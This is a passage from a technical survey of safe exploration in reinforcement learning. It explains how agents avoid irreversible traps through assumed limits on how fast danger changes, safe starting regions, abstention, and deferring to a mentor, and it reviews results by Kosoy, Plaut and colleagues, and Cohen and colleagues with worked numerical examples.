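4. Return to step 1, and stop when neither the zone nor the model changes.

In step 3, the agent learns about places it hasn't been. Suppose the agent moves along a line and has found that action 1 takes it from position 5 to position 6. Its model lists positions 5 to 9 as possible results of taking action 1 at position 6, and 9 is over an edge. If a change of one unit in the starting position can change the result by at most 2, the next position must lie between 4 and 8. The agent can delete 9, and if it has a safe action at each of the positions 5 to 8, it may now try the move. If the limit were 3, position 9 would stay on the list and the agent could not yet try the move.

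The paper also proves that some such assumption is necessary. Once the agent has the largest zone that its model allows, the zone can grow only if the agent rules out a possible next state for some state-action pair outside it. All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so it can't do this without a rule that connects the inside to the outside. This is the impossibility result for untried actions, applied to a whole region instead of one action.

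The zone and the agent's knowledge never shrink from one round to the next, so with finitely many states and actions the process must end. The paper calls the end point an *equilibrium*. The agent's final zone may be smaller than the truly safe one. An action beyond the border may be safe, but the agent can never try it if the action's list still includes a fatal possibility that no data from inside the zone can rule out.

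The experiments show how much this can matter. The first task was a *double integrator*, an object that moves along a line while the agent changes its speed, with 41 positions and 31 speeds. The second was a pendulum that had to stay near a fixed angle. The table gives the share of the truly safe zone that the agent reached for different values of the assumed limit L:

| Task | Assumed L | Rounds | Share of the safe zone reached |
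|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |

Raising the limit about 5%, from 1.90 to 2.00, reduced the share from everything to almost nothing. If the limit is slightly too cautious, the agent can't rule out enough possibilities to get started. In the pendulum task, the agent reached only about half the safe zone even with the standard settings. This may be partly because finding exactly which possibilities can be ruled out is NP-hard, so the algorithm finds only some of them. The rest of the zone may also be unreachable for an agent with this knowledge.

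The safe start mattered as much. In the first task, the agent knew the dynamics exactly in a small region around the resting point. With a radius of 2 in the states and 1 in the actions, it reached the whole safe zone. It reached only 0.44% of the zone when the radius in the states was cut to 1, and 0.04% when it knew the dynamics exactly only at the resting point. In a third task, in which a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, the agent had no such region and still reached 95.78% of the safe zone. It could start from states where the unicycle was past the obstacle and facing away from it, which were safe even under a rough model.

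The paper reports no violations of the constraints. But the tests on the double integrator used only limits at or above the true value, so they show the downside of too much caution but not what happens when a limit is too low. The paper also assumes that an episode can begin in any state. These fresh starts can't rescue the agent from a mistake, but they let it visit all of a zone without needing a way back from each part. The assumption would fail for a robot on Mars, because nobody could carry it to a new starting state.

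### Learning while declining to act

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits and risks an unlimited loss. No algorithm does well in this model if every input lies too far from the familiar one. For other cases, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that assumes the reward for committing changes by at most c per unit of distance, the same kind of limit that SafeMDP uses.

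The algorithm needs to know the number of rounds, T. It draws a *trusted region* around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small boxes. The agent then follows three rules:

- If the input lies outside the trusted region, abstain.
- If it lies in a box where the rewards so far prove that committing is harmful throughout the box, abstain.
- Otherwise commit, and record the reward.

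For a run of a million rounds with c = 1 and inputs on a line, the radius is about 13.8 and each box is 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,800 boxes. Committing is worth more than 0 at the familiar input, so it can't lose more than about 13.8 anywhere in the region. The agent can tolerate many such losses over a million rounds.

A SafeMDP agent enters a state only after showing that the state is safe, while Liaw and Plaut's agent commits in a trusted box until it has shown that doing so is harmful. It therefore makes mistakes on purpose, and relies on the limit c to keep the harm from each one tolerable. The limit also excludes the lethal copies, because a copy with a reward of minus a million at one point of the trusted region would need its reward to change far faster than c allows. If such a point does exist, the agent commits the first time an input lands on it, unless it has already stopped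 committing in that box.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's expected regret grows more slowly than T if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Apart from constants, and with n the number of dimensions of the input, the bound has two parts:

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs outside the trusted region)

The first part covers mistakes inside the region. Its exponent is 2/3 for inputs on a line and 11/12 for ten dimensions, so with many dimensions the bound is barely better than no bound. Even on a line, the logarithms make the bound weak for short runs. With all constants set to 1, the first part alone exceeds T until the run passes about 20 million rounds.

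The second part of the bound comes from abstaining. It is tiny if distant inputs are very rare, as they are under a bell curve. But if the share of inputs beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, about 7% of the inputs in a million rounds lie outside the region, and the run must grow to a trillion rounds before that share halves. If every input lies at distance T, the share is 100% and the bound becomes linear, as the impossibility result requires.

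Simulations of up to 500,000 rounds are consistent with this. Liaw and Plaut compared the cautious algorithm with a standard one that explores without regard to distance. Both algorithms did well when committing was good everywhere. When committing was good only near the familiar input, the standard algorithm still did well if inputs came from a bell curve, because distant inputs were rare. If inputs came from a distribution that often produces extreme values, the standard algorithm's losses were enormous, while the cautious one learned where to commit.

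None of this protects an agent from a real trap. Liaw and Plaut point out that an agent in their model can recover from any single loss if the run is long enough, and they suggest studying traps in future work. An agent that dies on its first bad commitment has no later rounds in which to recover. The option to abstain for a safe reward of 0 is also a strong assumption, because doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for a pilot who stops making decisions in mid-flight.

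### Seeing the danger in advance

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) object to an earlier method on the grounds that nearby states aren't always similar. Their agent can instead observe which states within a fixed number of steps are unsafe, as a robot with a good camera might, but it doesn't know how reliably its actions work. For example, it can see the edge of a narrow cliff but must learn how likely it is to slip.

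The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose it walks beside a pit and starts as if it had already seen one slip and one safe step. After eight more safe steps at the same spot, it estimates the risk of slipping as 1/10. Mitta and colleagues put an upper limit on the true risk with Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the average and the variance. In this example, the limit is 49% at 95% confidence. After 98 safe steps in total, it falls to about 5%.

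This assumption excludes every environment with a hidden danger inside the agent's field of view, however abruptly the ground changes. It doesn't exclude the lethal door world, where the agent sees the door but not what will happen to it inside the room. The agent also keeps a separate count for each action in each state, so it can reduce its uncertainty about a risky step only by taking that step. Whether it takes that step for the first time depends on its initial counts.

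### Can the agent check its assumptions?

A trace can refute an assumed limit on how fast safety changes. If two measurements 0.1 apart differ by 0.2, the value changes by an average of 2 per unit between them, so a limit of 0.5 is wrong unless noise explains the difference. But no finite set of measurements can confirm the limit, because the value may do anything where the agent hasn't measured. The steepest change found so far is only a lower bound on the maximum rate of change.

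Checking measurements against the assumed rate of change is still useful when the ground gets worse gradually. Suppose the safety value falls from 1.0 by 0.9 per unit, instead of the assumed 0.5. At distance 1.0 it is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, though the agent calculated that it would be at least 0.5. An agent that walks there in steps of 0.2 and measures accurately each time finds a value of 0.82 after the first step, when the assumed rate implies at least 0.9. It can turn back while the value is still well above the threshold. SafeMDP as published doesn't include this check, since it takes L as given. But the check can't help with the narrow cliff, where the measurements are flat up to the last one.

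*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* suggests estimating the limit from data collected beforehand. The method takes many random pairs of data points, records the steepest change among them, and repeats this many times. It then fits a statistical distribution to the recorded values and uses the distribution's end point as the estimate. This estimate can exceed every observed value, which improves on using the raw maximum, but the method still assumes that the data show some sign of the steep places. If a crack 0.1 wide crosses a stretch of 10 units, 100 randomly placed measurements miss it 37% of the time. Placing measurements at random also requires a good simulator or a robot one can risk losing, whereas an exploring agent collects its data where it already knows it is safe.

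The same paper advises users who don't know the limit to start with a high value and lower it until they get a reasonable result, though never below the true value. That condition is hard to meet without knowing the true value. In the double integrator, lowering the limit from 2.00 to 1.90 made the zone grow from about 1% to 100%, and both values were safe. Lowering it below 1.73 might also have produced a large zone, and users could not have told from its size alone that the guarantee no longer held.

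Sensors that work at a distance can reveal dangers before the agent reaches them. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover began with height maps made from orbit, with one measurement per metre, so an engineer could look for steep places before the rover moved. The map's resolution limits this check, and a crack much narrower than a metre may not appear.

A safe start is no easier to confirm. SafeMDP can begin with just one safe state and an action that leads back to it. Even a long record without harm in the hall, which seems to qualify, can't rule out a hazard that begins at the next step. SafeMDP rules this out by assuming that a state's safety value never changes, another assumption that a trace can refute but not confirm.

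The agent can partly check one condition of Liaw and Plaut's algorithm without risk, by counting how many inputs fall outside the trusted region. It can count them all because it sees each input before deciding whether to abstain. If none of the first 1,000 fall outside, the true share is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, provided that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The agent can't test the limit c without risk, because abstaining doesn't reveal what reward committing would have brought.

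## Can a mentor supply what observation cannot?

An agent can ask a *mentor* (or *advisor*) who knows the environment to pick an action in its place, instead of declining to act. It can do this at any step and learn from what the mentor chooses.

### How a mentor breaks the tie

Suppose the agent in the hall can hand a step to a mentor who knows what is behind the door. The mentor always stays in the hall in the lethal world, but in the safe world it opens the door one time in ten and otherwise stays. The mentor's choice becomes part of the trace, and its probability differs between the two worlds.

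An agent that opens the door only after seeing the mentor open it never enters the trap. It may miss the good room, but the chance that the mentor has not opened a safe door is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 delegated steps and about 1% after 44. The agent needed roughly 540 looks at the lamp beside the door to bring both mistakes down to 1%. The mentor is more informative because it never opens the door in the lethal world, rather than just opening it less often.

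The mentor's refusals are also evidence. Each time the mentor stays, the odds of the safe world fall by 10%, so an agent that started at even odds gives the safe world a probability just below 1% after 44 refusals. In Kosoy's pair of MDPs, where one of two actions leads to a trap, a single delegated step is enough to show the agent which MDP it is in.

All this depends on the agent knowing in advance that the mentor's behaviour is connected to the danger. If the mentor were guessing, its choices would have the same probability in both worlds, and the agent would learn as little from them as it does from the hall.

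### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm with a regret bound that assumes neither resets nor the absence of traps. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state.

The advisor has to be *ε-sane*, which means two things in every state:

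- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The mentor in the hall is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. It often stays when the room is safe, but staying one more step loses only 0.5 and leaves every later option open. The mentor can therefore perform poorly as long as it is safe.

The agent starts with N hypotheses. Each describes both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it, and the advisor is ε-sane under all of them. The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check:

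1. Give all N hypotheses the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw one hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and adopt a policy that is optimal for it.
3. Before taking the action this policy prescribes, check it against every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take it in this state under one of them, delegate. Otherwise, take it.
4. After each step, update the probabilities on the new state and on the advisor's action, if there was one.
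5. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that removes the hypothesis drawn in step 2, then until the interval ends take only actions that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses, and delegate when there are none.

The agent in the hall has two hypotheses, that the world is safe or that it is lethal. When it samples the lethal hypothesis, the best action is to stay, and because the mentor might stay in either world, the agent stays without asking. When it samples the safe hypothesis, the best action is to open the door. Ordinary posterior sampling would open it, but Kosoy's agent delegates to the mentor, because the mentor never opens the door under the lethal hypothesis. If the mentor opens the door, the probability of the lethal hypothesis drops to 0 and the agent can come and go freely. If the mentor keeps refusing, then with η at 0.01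 the agent drops the safe hypothesis after 44 refusals and stays in the hall permanently.

The agent delegates only when it is likely to learn something from the advisor's choice. In step 3, it gives a probability of at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor takes the action more than a fraction ε of the time, and at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor never takes it. Kosoy proves that seeing the advisor's choice then gives the agent an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

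A lower η makes the agent delegate more, while a higher η makes it more likely to discard the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1). The agent also takes calculated risks because it drops unlikely hypotheses. If a lamp had already lowered the lethal world's probability below η, the agent would open the door without asking anyone.

Kosoy measures the length of the run by the discount factor γ. The agent cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10,000 steps for γ = 0.9999. With η and T chosen to suit γ, the normalized regret is at most proportional to

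(1 − γ)^(1/4)

and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), apart from a small probability of exceeding any such limit. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. This is regret against the *best* policy, not against the advisor. In a row of slot machines with no traps, an advisor that pulls levers at random is sane, and an agent that always delegated to it would never improve, but Kosoy's agent learns which lever is best.

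Both bounds have large constants, including a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even with every other factor set to 1, the regret bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps. The proof also assumes that the agent knows γ in advance, that its list of hypotheses is finite and includes the truth, and that there are finitely many states, which the agent fully observes. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that wakes up in one of two identical halls, because that agent can't observe which hall it is in.

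### Multiplying the chances of survival

A robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so a method that relies on a finite list of states is of limited use to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* allows an unlimited variety of inputs. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

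Multiplying survival chances across rounds changes what counts as good performance. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round falls short of a perfect mentor by only 0.001 per round, which would be excellent by the standards of most learning theory. Over 1,000 rounds, its chance of survival is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The goal is therefore to make *total* regret go to zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

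The agent never sees its payoffs, since in practice one learns only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns solely from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to other inputs. The assumption that permits this is *local generalization*. If x and x′ are two inputs, then doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ changes the chance of survival by at most

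L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with doing what the mentor would do in x itself. Many methods for exploring alone also limit how fast danger can change, but this agent doesn't have to know L. It only has to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

Even with a mentor and local generalization, the agent may fail. The paper proves that any algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many short sections. Each section has its own right action, which is always safe, and a wrong one, which is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges. The agent can't learn the right action for one section from the mentor's answer about another.

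Take L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million rounds, with 100 questions to the mentor. The agent has to guess in at least 9,900 of the sections, and it is wrong in about half of them. A wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes nearly 500,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The mentor would have survived for certain. (The number of sections matters. With a million of them, the limit L makes each mistake so mild that an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of about 78%.)

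The mentor in this proof needs a policy with thousands of unrelated switches. The agent does much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler class, such as "act if the reading is below some cutoff". The paper uses two standard measures of a class's complexity. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the right answer after every round. If this number is finite, the agent can succeed whatever order the inputs come in. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that the policies in the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the cutoff rule. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that they are drawn at random from distributions that don't put too much probability on a small region.

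The paper ends with an open question: can an agent with a mentor also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets? Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answer yes and give a more general version of the algorithm. In each state, the agent does the following:

1. A learning program that predicts the mentor's behaviour proposes an action.
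2. The agent looks through its stored examples for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance r away, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and stores the answer as a new example.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of these steps it asks anyway, to train the program in step 1.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Suppose a run has 100 million steps and a state is a single number. The recommended settings are about a million random questions and an r of 0.0001. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the policy class, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, and each disagreement causes at most 0.0001 × L of harm, so the total harm is at most about 0.01 × L.

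Plaut and colleagues extend their result from survival to reward by applying local generalization to the transitions of the MDP. Borrowing the mentor's action from a state at distance r changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L × r. When L is 1, these changes add up to about 0.01 over the run, so at every step the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in any given part of the environment. Since rewards are at most 1, being in worse states than the mentor lowers the agent's reward by at most about 0.01 per step. The mentor in this comparison starts from the same place as the agent and makes its own choices from there, so if the mentor is in heaven and the agent is in hell, the agent's regret grows at every step.

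With n for the number of dimensions of a state or input, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Result | Goal | Total regret | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | Survival | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues | Survival | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues | Reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

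With one dimension, the last formula gives an agent that asks questions on about 3% of the steps in a run of a million. With ten dimensions, the figure is 53%, and it doesn't fall to 10% until the run reaches 10²² steps. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so although the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle, it offers little to an engineer. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

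These agents also have a lower target than Kosoy's. Their regret is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never opens a safe door, an agent that stays in the hall forever has no regret.

### Mentee: asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, then designed one that leaves exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, can face any computable environment. It has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or defers to the mentor.

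Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. It measures learning by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its beliefs after a stretch of mentorship and its beliefs before. Some facts come to light only if the mentor acts for several steps in a row, so Mentee considers stretches of every length m. Its probability of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, c × Vₘ,ₖ/m)

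where c is a constant, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and Vₘ,ₖ is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to get from m steps of mentorship. One-step stretches have a total weight of 1/2, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12. All the weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. Looking back k steps keeps the probability from collapsing halfway through a stretch, which gives Mentee a fair chance of completing it.

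Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those Mentee considers, its probability of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If the probability kept rising above some fixed level, Mentee would gain at least a fixed amount of information each time, and the total would eventually exceed its initial uncertainty, which is impossible.

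Mentee also ran on the ten-by-ten grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had explored until they fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Reward cells lay at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than any of those three agents or its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The experiment shows that a safe but aimless mentor can be enough, but it doesn't test a mentor that makes mistakes.

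Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment only on observations and rewards, and keeps them separate from its beliefs about the mentor. In the hall, the mentor could therefore refuse to open the door a thousand times without changing Mentee's belief about the room. If Mentee gives the lethal world a probability of 40%, it opens the door itself as soon as it has a turn to act. Kosoy's agent avoids this weakness because each of its hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

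In the grid, Mentee's prior probably protected it from traps. Mentee initially thought each unseen cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a reward or a trap, and a one-in-four chance of losing 30 per step forever is a good reason to avoid unseen cells. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that a bad generalization could still destroy Mentee while it pursues reward. The guarantee about Mentee's value doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor that takes over from Mentee's current position, which may be inside a trap.

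### An agent that respects precedent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is more careful when it acts alone. It considers the most probable environments, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those environments.

Without a mentor, such an agent would stay in the hall forever, out of the same kind of paranoia that keeps a Bayesian agent from lifting its arm. The mentor provides the exploration it lacks. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates what that policy would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers when every action has a worst case of 0.

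The main theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes that event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or nobody does. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof uses the lethal copy from the impossibility argument, this time in the agent's favour:

1. Let μ be the true environment and E the event. Define μ_E as an environment that copies μ exactly until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards.
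2. Before E, every trace has the same probability in both, so the agent's belief in μ_E always stays at the same fraction f of its belief in μ. Evidence can't count against the copy without counting equally against the truth.
3. The agent's belief in the truth seldom falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
4. The belief in μ_E is therefore also unlikely to fall very low. As long as it exceeds 1 − β, μ_E is among the environments the agent considers.
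5. In μ_E, any action that causes E is worth 0. The agent prefers any action with a better worst case, and if there is none, it defers.

If w is the prior probability of the true environment, the chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent by itself is at most

(1 − β)/(f × w)

Suppose w is 1% and f is a tenth. Then β must be 0.99999 to bring the risk below 1%. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives 10, which doesn't limit the risk. A period under the mentor's control before the agent takes over can help. If it raises the agent's belief in the truth to 50%, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

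The set of environments the agent considers must include both the true environment and the copy μ_E, and true rewards must always be above 0. This set consists of every environment that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, so a program within similar limits must be able to check whether E has happened. Under a prior that favours simple environments, f tends to be smaller for events that take longer to describe, so a fixed β protects best against simple events. Nobody can run this agent outside very simple settings.

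The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has opened a door, the theorem does not rule out the agent opening it again.

As β approaches 1, the agent also becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would *never* take in the same situation, if a program can check this within the limits. The agent can still act differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The agent's value at least matches the mentor's in the long run, and it asks questions less and less often, though the paper gives no rate for either.

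### What if the mentor doesn't know?

A mentor may know no more about the room than the agent does. Suppose it can't see behind the door, so it always stays, to be careful. In the safe world, this mentor never takes the best action, so it isn't sane in Kosoy's sense. Her agent would take the mentor's 44 refusals as evidence of a trap and give up a good room forever. If the mentor instead opens the door one time in ten, whatever is behind it, it will eventually lead the agent into the trap, because actions delegated to the mentor have real effects.

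Even an expert would find it hard to meet the "never" in Kosoy's condition. If a mentor mistakenly opens the lethal door once in 1,000 delegated steps, an agent that delegates 44 times has about a 4% chance of being trapped this way.

Another objection is that mentors can't always recognize danger. It applies most strongly to methods in which a person watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* points out that this person may not see that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never have carried out anything so complicated themselves. Cohen and colleagues would prefer intervention if the mentor could be trusted to recognize risky actions, because it interrupts the agent less. Learning from what a mentor *does* avoids relying on that judgment. If two obscure compounds would explode when mixed,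 a chemist who has never mixed them protects a pessimistic agent from the explosion, even without knowing about the danger. But the agent also forgoes every harmless mixture the chemist never tried.

Kosoy answers the worry about ignorance by arguing that no method can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that for any task a person can accomplish, this knowledge already exists. The remaining problem is getting it into the algorithm. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so letting a person act is easier than having them specify an environment. This is convincing for surgery, one of Kosoy's examples, but it doesn't help with a task that nobody has done, where there may be no one who could pass the test of sanity.

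The mentor's knowledge also had to come from somewhere. The mentor in the hall may have built the house, or seen someone else walk in and not come out. Surgeons learn partly from operations that went wrong for other people's patients. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a mistake can break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. In each case the learner is protected only because someone else has borne the risk or removed it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

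### States that no mentor has covered

Kosoy's agent can apply what it learned in one state to another only through its hypotheses. If those leave it unsure whether the advisor would take any given action in a new state, it delegates to the advisor.

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks the mentor for help whenever its nearest example is too far away. This is safe but can require many questions, because their number grows with the nth power of the range of states the agent meets. If the agent keeps meeting new states, so that the range grows in proportion to T, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will ever become self-sufficient.

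A new state that looks familiar is more dangerous. Suppose the room locks on the agent's 1,001st step inside, and the mentor always leaves just before that. If the agent's description of its state includes the number of steps, it can tell step 1,000 from step 10 and will ask the mentor again. If the description leaves the count out, the two states are at distance zero, so the agent finds an example in which the mentor stayed, stays as well, and is locked in.

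Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent observes the full state and that situations a small distance apart carry similar risks. In their example, an X-ray shows a 3 mm spot and another shows a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good description has to place the two spots far apart, although the agent needs only the distances and not the description. An agent that could measure such distances perfectly would have a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge is a major open problem.

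Asking for help also works only if the mentor answers in time. In all of these models, the mentor chooses before the environment changes, which is realistic for a surgeon standing beside a robot but not for an engineer on Earth supervising a rover on Mars. Even when the agent is right to ask, the mentor can only guess if the situation is new to them too.
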